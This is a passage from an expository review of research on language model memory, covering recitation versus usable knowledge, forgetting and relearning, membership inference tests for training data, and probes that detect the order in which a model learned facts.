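
The missing half of the pattern is a language model that can recite a text but cannot use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced one in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. They then trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on only these biographies, for 540 passes. Given the preceding text, the model correctly predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time.

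They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the other half. It learned the answers for the first half almost perfectly. For the second half, whose biographies it had memorized just as well, it got 9.7% right. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, did no better.

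Accuracy on the second half rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, each with different phrasing and a different sentence order. It was 41% when the sentences were reworded but kept in the same order, and 70% when the same sentences appeared in five different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read a person's employer at different points in the biography. In the model trained on one wording, the probe was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the position just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. The model had in effect learned that someone born on a certain date in a certain city, with a certain degree, worked at Meta. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text. That model had attached the facts to the person's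 name, which is all a question provides.

The probe results are some evidence against the objection that the model knew the facts but had trouble with questions. The probe did not involve a question, and it still found no employer when the model had seen only the name. But the model was given several sentences of context in the recitation test and a name in the question test, so the tests differed in their cues as well as their tasks.

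The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions and answers, then got better at the biographies of the same people, and only later became able to answer questions about everyone else. Varied biographies for some people also raised accuracy for people who had only one. A model's ability to use a memorized text therefore depends partly on the other texts it has learned from.

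### Turning rote memory into knowledge

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a model can learn to use facts it first memorized by rote, without varied wording. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an already trained model, and invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. They first had the model memorize the pairs joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned it on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

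After 20 passes of rote learning, the model answered 36% of questions in a range of wordings. One pass through 50 of the pairs for each relation, using one wording of the question, raised this to 76%. The table shows how the result depended on the amount of rote learning for the relation between books and their authors.

| Passes in the rote phase | Correct, wording used in the second phase | Correct, new wordings |
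|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The second phase included half of the facts, which might inflate these scores. Wu and colleagues also ran a version where the second phase contained only one fact in one wording, repeated for eight passes. The model then answered 75–76% of questions in new wordings. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after fine-tuning on English questions only.

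The position of the answer probably explains why this result differs from that of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose model stayed at 9.7% after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people. In Wu and colleagues' sentences, the answer comes straight after the name and the token X, so the model had to link it to the name. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, only the birth date came straight after the name, and it was the one fact the fine-tuned model could often retrieve. Wu and colleagues' model had also learned ordinary language beforehand, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's.

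The token X also mattered, since the model could not generalize when Wu and colleagues had it memorize pairs of names with nothing between them. With X, the second phase seems to have taught the model what X meant, because its internal activity after X became more similar to its activity after related questions but not after unrelated ones. The stored pairs could also take on a second meaning. After fine-tuning on false statements that some of the mothers were abusing their children, the model applied the accusation to the other pairs too and still answered the original questions correctly.

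Rote learning helped less with reasoning. After training on some reversed examples, the model correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about other mothers and children, compared with 100% when it had the original fact in its context window. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy stayed at 14% for up to 15 passes of rote learning and rose to 36% at 20. Multiple-choice accuracy on the same task was 16% at both 15 and 20 passes, so the jump may not mean much.

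Still, the main result makes it harder to treat recitation and knowledge as separate stores. One question and answer can hardly have taught the model 99 other facts. Those facts were already in the weights, but the model had no way to reach them from an ordinary question.

### Facts written one after another

A model can also lose the ability to use a fact it once had. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B one at a time, without going back to earlier ones. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact.

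The researchers graded each answer both leniently and strictly. When asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model that only repeated the melting rule passed the lenient grading and failed the strict one. Immediately after training on repeated statements, models scored 26–28 percentage points higher on lenient than on strict grading, compared with 3–4 points after training on varied examples. Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps didn't consistently help with the harder questions. This is a milder version of Allen-Zhu and Li's result, in models that already knew a great deal.

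After training on all 20 facts, the model given repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly, and the model given varied examples answered 46% correctly. To test whether varied examples had stored each fact more firmly, O'Neill and colleagues compared different kinds of training for one original fact and for the ten facts that followed it.

| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
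|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures are strict accuracy on the original fact. Almost all of the difference between them comes from the later training, so whether the model could still use a fact depended much more on what it learned next than on how it had learned that fact.

The researchers then looked for traces of the facts that the model could no longer use. They measured the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact and calculated the share of the original gain that remained:

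share kept = (log p_now − log p_before) / (log p_after − log p_before),

where "before" and "after" refer to the training on that fact. If the log-probability rose from −40 to −10 during training and later fell to about −19, the model kept 69% of the gain. That was the median in 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. When it failed, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later (the matching percentage is a coincidence).

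A trace of a fact can therefore remain after a model loses the ability to answer questions about it. The model failed even simple questions that asked it to state the fact, so it had lost both recall and use. It still assigned the statement a higher probability, which is a weaker form of memory. Familiarity with the format could explain some of that higher probability, because the later facts used the same two formats. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that repeated statements moved the weights further than varied examples did, which may account for some of the forgetting. General ability also declined. Even with varied examples, the average score on a set of unrelated problems fell from 81% to 62%.

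### Forgetting as lost access

Psychologists have long distinguished the memories a person has stored from those they can reach at a given moment, a distinction Tulving helped establish in 1966. When a language model loses access to facts it still stores, researchers call it spurious forgetting. Earlier studies had found that recall drops sharply at the start of new training and returns with some replay of the old material. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the difference between storage and access is easy to see, because the lost facts come back without any replay.

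Researchers trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from different lists. People in group A might come only from one set of cities, for example, and people in group B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes all came from B's lists. Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as training continued, and then declined slowly. When the new people's attributes came from both groups' lists, recall declined slowly, without the initial collapse.

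A much smaller model shows how this happens. Each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for the question:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i.

All facts share the part μ, e_i is specific to one fact, and α sets how much they share. The network turns each key into a hidden state, a further list of numbers from which it computes scores for the possible answers. When it trains on new facts, the hidden state h of an old fact moves at a rate of roughly

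dh/dt = −α · δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The specific parts of different keys mostly cancel out, so every old fact moves in the same direction, towards the answers that the new facts have in common.

Suppose the correct answer to an old question has a score of 8, the next-best answer on the same list has 5, and the best answer on the other list has 3. A shift that adds 6 to every score on the other list raises its best answer to 9, so the model gives that wrong answer. The correct answer still has the highest score on its own list, so removing the shift makes it the model's answer again.

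Training removes the shift by itself because of normalization, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. If the shared shift has length 3 and the part specific to a fact has length 1, at right angles to it, rescaling the total to 1 leaves only about 0.32 of the specific part. Shrinking the specific parts of new facts helps early on, when they still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, shrinking them hurts, so further training reduces the shift for old and new facts alike. Each old fact also drifts in its own direction, which causes the slow decline that doesn't reverse.

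Palit and colleagues confirmed the explanation in the larger model by subtracting the average change in the answer scores of the old facts, which eliminated the collapse but left the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tested its recall of real facts it already knew, which also collapsed. Recall recovered when the new facts were arbitrary ones about invented people, but not when they were about real products, where the type of product gives a clue to its manufacturer. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

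Someone who tested the model with questions, as K.C. was tested, at the lowest point of the collapse would have concluded that it had lost its knowledge of group A, when most of it was still in the weights. The same mistake is possible when an edit stops a model from reciting a passage.

### Relearning as a test of what remains

One way to look for hidden memories is to teach the material again and see whether it takes less work, a method that Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced for human memory in 1885. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied it to facts with unusually careful controls. One invented fact was that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Qwen2.5-1.5B could have one of three histories with such a fact:

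- It learned that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- It saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often, but never together.
- It learned that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Each fact's history varied across training runs, so differences between the facts could not bias the comparison. The model then trained on a stream of about 3,000 other facts, and Zhou taught it the correct answer starting from a checkpoint partway through that stream.

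Zhou measured the model's log-odds for the correct answer among eight options, L = log(p / (1 − p)), and compared how much L rose during the first 16 steps of relearning. On 192 facts set aside for the final test, L rose 0.177 more for facts the model had once learned than for facts whose parts it had seen only separately, which means the odds of the correct answer grew by an extra factor of about 1.19. Earlier training on wrong answers gave no such advantage, so practice at answering the question does not seem to explain it. Prior learning saved about 0.69 of a training step, or 18% of the roughly four steps needed to teach a new fact.

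These controls address the worry about format in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, because the first two histories differ only in whether the model was ever trained on the two names together. But the saving is small, and forgetting was incomplete. When relearning began, the log-odds of the correct answer were still about 0.4 higher for facts the model had once learned, a gap more than twice the later saving. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted statistically for this head start, but Zhou does not claim that the adjustments removed every difference. Attempts to make the model forget more thoroughly damaged it so badly that the comparison became meaningless.

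### The two directions side by side

*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset built for studying how models learn facts from invented documents, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a pair of general-purpose language models, inserted passages from books into the training data up to 128 times. Neither model memorized them, because the training loss skipped selected tokens. The reverse case, recitation without knowledge, is less straightforward.

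| Case | Recall of the wording | Use of the facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B after the curvature edit | Mostly gone | Mostly kept, rare facts worst affected | Lost |
| *Apertus*, passages repeated up to 128 times | None | Not part of the recitation test | Never gained |
| Biographies in one wording | Over 99% of first tokens | 9.7% | Never gained |
| Invented facts just after repeated statements | Often able to state the fact | Much weaker | Never gained |
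| The 54 failed cases after 20 facts | 69% of the likelihood gain, but unable to state the fact | None | Lost, or out of reach |

This is not yet a double dissociation by the standard neuropsychologists apply to patients. K.T. and W.B. presumably could both read normally before they became ill. But the models that recited without understanding had never been able to use the facts, and the models that lost the ability to use facts also lost the ability to state them. None of these experiments started with a model that could both recite and use facts, then removed only its ability to use them. The rows also come from different models and material, so they aren't comparable to two patients who took the same tests.

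Three confounds remain. The first is difficulty, because recitation tests require much longer exact answers than factual questions do. The second is frequency, which the biography experiment controls for by using the same biographies in both tests. The curvature edit does not control for it, and accuracy fell most on the rarest facts. The third is question format, because a model may know a fact but fail to give it when the question is asked in a particular way. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can give inconsistent answers to questions with the same meaning. It introduces a test that changes only the name used for the person or thing in the question.

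An experiment could address all three. Researchers would add biographies of invented people to ordinary training data, showing some five times and others 500 times, in one wording or in many. They would test each fact in two ways, by having the model continue the original biography and by having it answer a question. Both tests would use the same preceding sentences and the same eight possible answers. The researchers would keep only the facts on which the model passed both tests equally well. Using half of the people, they would search for one edit to the model that damages continuation and another that damages answering, then try both edits on the other half. Random edits of the same size would show how much the damage to the two abilities can differ by chance.

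If the two abilities depend on separate systems, each edit should impair one test and spare the other at every frequency. If the direction of the loss changed with frequency, Bullinaria's explanation would fit better. Retraining with Zhou's three histories would then help show whether an edit had erased the facts or only blocked access to them. Even a clean result would show only that memory for exact wording is separate from memory for usable facts, and researchers would need a further test of source memory before calling either episodic.

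## Whether a model carries a detectable trace of a particular training text

A model may assign a text a lower loss because the text was in its training data, even if it can neither recite the text nor answer questions about it. Anyone who can see the probability a model gives each token can compute that loss. Membership inference is the attempt to judge from such behaviour whether a given text was in the training data. An author might use it to show that a developer trained on their book, and a researcher might use it to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test.

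### Recognition after one exposure

An early experiment suggested that traces of particular training texts are easy to detect. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, copied the design of a 1967 study of human memory. Orhan trained 19 language models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, then paired each sentence with an unseen one from the same blogs. A model counted as recognising the studied sentence if its loss was lower on that sentence. After one exposure, almost all the models were right nearly every time, and they were much more accurate than the people in the 1967 study. Accuracy stayed very high even when the unseen sentence differed only by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation".

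Recall took more exposures. Given the first half of a studied sentence, no model came close to recalling the rest perfectly after one exposure, but most were nearly perfect after three. Orhan then continued training GPT-J, one of the models, on news text. Recall dropped steeply over the first 10 or so updates and then declined slowly. For ordinary sentences, it was still above chance after 100,000 updates. For sequences of random words, it fell to chance after about 10 updates, but the model still had a lower loss on the sequences it had studied than on new ones, which shows that a trace can remain after a model is no longer able to reproduce a text.

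Remembering a text is much easier under these conditions than during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In this experiment, Orhan trained the models on only the 600 sentences and tested them immediately afterwards. Orhan had also tuned the learning rate and batch size to maximise memory, over about 20,000 runs in all. A model previously trained on only 143 million tokens gave similar results, which suggests that the ability appears early in training, but it was trained on the sentences under the same favourable conditions.

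The test was also easier than the one an investigator faces. Orhan's models had to rank two sentences, one of which they had certainly been trained on. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on their book has no such pair, and has to decide how low the loss must be to indicate that it was.

### One exposure in ordinary training

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of one exposure to a text in a realistic training run. The developers of OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, had released it along with the data and data order for the last 50 billion tokens before its training as an assistant. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. They had paired documents with similar sources, lengths and losses, and randomly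 chose one from each pair to include. The released model, which had trained on neither document in each pair, served as a control.

For each document d, they calculated

gain(d) = average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the twin,

and then subtracted the gain of the held-out document from the gain of its inserted partner. Across 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the average difference was 0.022. That makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs, and a result this lopsided could not plausibly come from the coin tosses alone.

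A membership test is still a poor basis for deciding whether one particular document was in the training data. Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With the twin for comparison, which no real investigator would have, the AUC was 0.767. When Banaei and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of the held-out documents, the test correctly flagged 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 200 documents out of 100,000 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag about 998 others.

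With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which tend to be short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Adjusting each score for its own statistical noise raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%.

The obstacle is variation between documents. The average effect was 0.022, but its standard deviation across pairs was 0.031, so the average was only 0.71 standard deviations. Variation of this kind cancels out when an investigator combines many pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs roughly

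n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

pairs, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for those two rates. Thirteen matched pairs are therefore enough to show that a developer trained on a collection, even though the same scores say little about any one document in it.

Detection is also harder with a less ideal comparison model. A model trained on the same data in another order worked almost as well as the twin, and needed 14 pairs. The version of OLMo saved before the 50-billion-token stage needed 87 pairs. With no comparison model, loss gave an AUC of 0.519 and the best alternative gave 0.566.

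More computing power does not make detection reliable for single texts either. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, compared each target model with 128 reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not. For models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Many training texts were classified correctly only about half the time, and changing the random seed that set the order of the data could reverse the result.

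### How many copies it takes

Repetition makes detection much easier. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into their models' training text, choosing at random how many times each would appear. The table shows the AUC of the plain loss test, which uses no comparison model, for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens.

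| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Generated biographies | Questions from a standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using the twin for comparison, Banaei and colleagues found that the average effect on scientific papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At the threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out papers, the detection rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so the threshold depended on one or two papers.

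Results are far less encouraging for naturally repeated text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels and used a public index to count their exact copies in the training data of OLMo-2 and Pythia. For comparison, Nik Khah mostly changed one word in a real sentence and checked that the new version appeared nowhere in the data. On OLMo-2 1B, the loss test had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, so detection did not improve with more copies over that range. For 12 famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83.

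People quote, adapt and discuss famous lines, which may also be easier to predict for other reasons. Nik Khah tried to separate exposure from these factors by comparing the losses of an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model on the same sentence. The model whose training data contained more copies of the sentence should have the lower loss. Among 747 ordinary sentences, each compared only with others from the same novel, the correlation between relative number of copies and relative loss was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion weights. That has the expected sign but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The same test isn't useful for the famous lines, because all 12 were more common in OLMo-2's data and the ratio between the two counts varied much less.

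In what Nik Khah calls a pincer, exposure leaves only a faint trace when a text has an ordinary number of copies, and at very high numbers its effect can't be separated from that of the text's fame. Nik Khah suggests random insertion as one way around this, and Wei and colleagues had already done it. The passages they inserted from little-read books were no more famous than the ones they held back, yet 64 copies made them almost perfectly detectable. Repetition can therefore leave a strong trace even when a text isn't famous.

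The threshold of about a thousand copies also depends on the size of the training set and the sentences tested. Wei and colleagues found that a larger training set dilutes memorization. If dilution were exactly proportional, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to about 500 in the 4 trillion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which would bring the two studies' results much closer together. Nik Khah's sentences were also very short, which may have made them harder to detect. When Banaei and colleagues used only the first 16 tokens of a paper, the AUC was 0.587, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096. A one-word edit also shares most of its words with the original sentence, so the model's memory of the original may make the edit more probable too, which would hide part of the effect.

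### What looks like familiarity

The one-word edits had another flaw. The original sentence had a lower loss than its edit in over 90% of pairs, and the gap was about the same whether the training data contained one copy of the original or a hundred. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model that has learned English well will give that a higher probability than "rather a week" even if it has never trained on the sentence. A test that picks the lower-loss version as the original would therefore seem excellent at detecting training data while mostly detecting good word choice. Orhan's test with synonyms has the same weakness, since many of the original sentences probably had a lower loss even before the models trained on them.

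The choice of comparison texts matters for the famous lines too. When Nik Khah replaced the edited versions with newly written modern sentences, the AUC for the same model and the same 12 lines rose from 0.83 to 0.94, though the difference is uncertain with so few lines.

Period and document type cause the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers have often treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, but the two groups can differ in style and subject. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) examined this with statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, published between 2000 and 2026. For models trained only on text from before a known date, average log-probability usually ranked documents from after that date as more familiar than earlier ones, because the Fed's language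 had changed over the decades in a way that made the later documents easier to predict.

Arunkumar and colleagues then searched OLMo-2's pretraining data for distinctive 14-word stretches from each document. They found such stretches for 183 of 189 statements released up to 2022, but for only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. Min-K%, a commonly used membership score that averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20% of a text's tokens, separated statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83. Anyone who pooled the two types could easily mistake this difference between document types for evidence of membership. Within a single year and document type, the score separated the documents they had found in the data from the rest with an AUC of only 0.54, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

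Even with a good comparison model, a test can mistake unseen documents for training data, because training on some documents makes similar ones more predictable. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers. The papers they held out gained 0.042 per token, more than the extra 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data. Using more documents makes this mistake more likely. When they compared groups of 13 held-out papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The 13-pair result holds only when each document has a properly matched partner.

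### Reading the order of training

Using the order of the training data can avoid these confounds. Developers normally shuffle their data, so a text's position in the sequence is unrelated to its fame, style or date. If a model's loss on the texts correlates with that order, the model must have some connection to that training run.

Potts illustrates this with batches of text from different points in one model's training. A copy of the model saved after 80,000 steps had the lowest loss on the batch from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Its loss was highest on a batch from step 100,000, which it had not yet been trained on. A model trained on the same data in a different order did not show this ranking. The pattern is called palimpsestic memorization, after parchments on which earlier writing remains faintly visible beneath later writing.

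Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned it into a test of a model's descent. Suppose Alice trains a model and suspects that Bob's chatbot is a modified copy. She takes n texts from her training data, notes the step t_i at which her model trained on each text x_i, and obtains the log-probability that Bob's model gives to it. The test statistic is the rank correlation

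ρ = rank correlation of log p_Bob(x_i) with t_i.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the two lists. It is 1 if every later text is more probable than every earlier one, and close to zero if the orders are unrelated. Because some texts are simply easier than others, Alice can improve the test by first subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated model gives to each text. To find out whether ρ is larger than chance would produce, she calculates

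t = ρ · √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)).

The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, too weak to detect with only a handful of texts. If ρ = 0.01, then with 10,000 texts t is about 1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in six. With a million texts, t is about 10, and the probability of getting that by chance is below 1 in 10²². The correlation is equally weak in both cases, and the loss on any one text would still be almost useless for estimating when the model trained on it.

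In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed fewer texts than this for many models. They tested over 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, using 100,000 tokens of training text for the Pythia group and 5 million for the OLMo group. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a result by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The three Pythia descendants that were hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent mistake in a widely used research model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped. It is documented as having been trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed, but its losses follow the order of the version that still contained them.

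Alice's task is harder if she can see only text that Bob's model has written. One method counts how many eight-token sequences in that text also occur in each batch of her training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. The other method needs much less text but more computing. Alice retrains copies of her model on a reshuffled version of the last part of her data, then checks whether Bob's text is unusually probable under the original compared with the copies. With two such copies of OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of about 0.0014, though this varied widely between samples.

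The fading also depends on the learning rate. In the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents had a larger effect at first, but more training followed that could overwrite it. The effect of documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates peaked at 0.084, and 21% of that survived to the end. The effect of those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at 0.022, and 82% survived. Both finished at about 0.018, so a test of only the finished model could miss that most of the early documents' trace had been lost. Wei and colleagues saw a more familiar pattern in models trained from scratch, where the finished model had not memorized texts inserted only during the first quarter of training.

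### What this means for the dependence test

The dependence test is whether a model's memory of some content depends on one document. Banaei and colleagues' random insertions show that one exposure in realistic training is enough, on average, for a document to leave its own trace, but they do not give a usable answer for most individual documents. Counterfactual memorization avoids this problem by averaging over many models, but the result describes what training on a text tends to do. The flipping verdicts in Hayes and colleagues' experiments suggest that a particular model may differ from that average because of the order in which it happened to receive its data.

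Further training can also change which documents show the strongest trace. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full process that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant. The average effect kept 89% of its size, but the correlation between each pair's effect before and after was only 0.32. An investigator who picked out the documents most familiar to the model before this process would therefore often pick different ones after it.

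The trace a text leaves is closer to familiarity than to recall. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their method rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. For the easiest of the 713, the model would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

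However, part of the trace survives changes in wording and layout. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as text from their source files, then measured the effect on text from the PDF versions. About 35% of the effect carried over, although with 271 pairs the true figure could be between 10% and 53%. A model may therefore pass the dependence test partly because it learned a document's content, which would count as semantic memory.

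Failing to detect a trace is even weaker evidence that none exists. Arunkumar and colleagues also gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had exceeded 2%. Models that could not have known the answer reached an AUC of up to 0.64 by associating certain periods with growth. Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a set of models restricted to text from before each date. Those six had evidently learned something about the outcomes from their training data, whether or not anyone could identify the source documents. A membership score can also be near chance when a trace exists. Loss alone scored 0.519 on the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted, even though comparing the model with its twin showed that those documents had left a trace.

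## Whether a model can tell when it learned something and say so

Kuditipudi and colleagues could find traces of training order in a model's losses because they had the developer's record of that order. The source test instead concerns whether the model itself holds information about when it was trained on a document. The most direct evidence comes from *Fresh in Memory*, in which Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught models invented names in a known order and then looked for that order in the models' internal activity.

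### Six sets of invented names

They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use what it already knew about them. For each person, they wrote four questions with short answers, about details such as date of birth, region and occupation. They then split the people into six similar sets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on one set after another, making five passes through each.

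Afterwards they gave the model a question that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its internal activity before it answered. They averaged the activity over all the names in each set, which gave six lists of numbers, c₁ to c₆. The difference between the last and the first defines a direction, and the position of set k along it is

s_k = c_k · (c₆ − c₁) / ‖c₆ − c₁‖.

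The six sets lined up along this direction in the exact order of training. The method guarantees that sets 1 and 6 end up apart, but not that the other four fall between them in the right order. Directions calculated from other pairs, such as sets 3 and 5, gave the same order, although those from sets 1 and 2 or sets 2 and 3 misplaced a few neighbours. Four separate training runs with different names produced roughly parallel lines. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction was already present in the model before fine-tuning.

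The averages lined up, but individual names overlapped a great deal, so the researchers trained probes on 80% of the names from two sets and tested them on the remaining 20%. The probes distinguished names in set 1 from names in set 6 with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They could not have memorized which set each test name belonged to, because they were not trained on those names. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart, and sets 1 and 2 were harder to tell apart than sets 5 and 6.

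The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and, with about 85% accuracy, in Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with an adapter. One pass through a larger and more varied collection worked as well as five passes through the smaller one, so the effect did not depend on repetition. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled all the sets together from the start. The 2026 conference version of *Fresh in Memory* reports the same main figures.

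### Recency, amount of training and a signal that outlasts both

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the signal records when the model first learned a name, as a date stamp would, by training the model again on one of the earlier sets as a seventh stage. That set moved to the recent end of the line, so the signal does not preserve the time of first exposure. Sets originally trained after the repeated one sometimes moved with it and changed places with each other.

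A set also appeared more recent when the model went through it 15 times instead of five. The researchers expect that if the model went through one set 30 times and then another set three times, the first would wrongly appear more recent. The signal therefore seems to reflect a memory's strength more than its date, and strength is a fair guide to age only if all the memories started out equally strong.

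But strength does not explain everything either. The researchers gave the six-stage model 30 further passes through all the sets shuffled together. Although the model had then trained on every name the same number of times and equally recently, a probe could still distinguish set 1 from set 6 with about 63% accuracy. In a version with more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. With roughly 1,070 names in the test, chance alone would seldom move accuracy more than three points from 50%. Most of the decline came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed nearly level. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with prediction. They leave open what the remaining signal measures.

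A probe could also succeed only because recent names produced, for example, stronger activity or more confident answers. The researchers checked 13 such statistics in a model trained in two stages, six describing the activity and seven describing the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. For each group of statistics, they sorted names into bins by their combination of values and discarded names until every bin held equal numbers from both stages. If a bin had 30 early names and 50 late ones, they would keep 30 of each.

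New probes trained on the balanced names did about as well as probes trained on an equally small random sample at eight of the last ten token positions. The researchers also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and balanced the names by how confident and varied the continuations were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions but left the rest of the signal intact. These checks rule out a few easily measured by-products of strength but not strength itself, which a model could represent as a direction in its activity without any change in the activity's overall size or the model's confidence.

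### Dating a name and dating a training question

In the main experiment, the model learned everything about a name in a single stage, so the probe only had to identify when the name had appeared. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version with two stages in which every name appeared in both, with different questions in each. In stage 1 the model might learn when "sjdhf" was born, and in stage 2 what "sjdhf" did for a living. The probe then had to identify which stage had contained a particular question about the name, and how recently the name had appeared was no help.

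Accuracy was only about 60%. This signal disappeared after further training on shuffled data, whereas the signal for names survived the same training. The smaller number of stages does not explain the lower accuracy, because *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, a 2025 workshop version of the study, reports about 90% accuracy for names with two sets.

This result bears most directly on episodic memory, because one question about one name at one point in training is the nearest thing in these experiments to an event. The model can tell fairly well when a name appeared in training, but it can hardly tell when it saw a particular question about that name. Similarly, a person might know they met a colleague only recently but have little idea which of two conversations brought up the colleague's home town. Davies and Clayton's standard for animals requires what,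 where and when to form a single memory, and in the model the link between what and when is weak and short-lived.

The second experiment was harder in one respect, since stage 2 trained the model on every name again and may have blurred what remained of stage 1. But ordinary training also repeats names constantly. Texts that mention Paris are scattered throughout a model's training data, so the model has no single date to store for when it learned about Paris. The 60% result is therefore probably a better guide to ordinary models than the 90% one.

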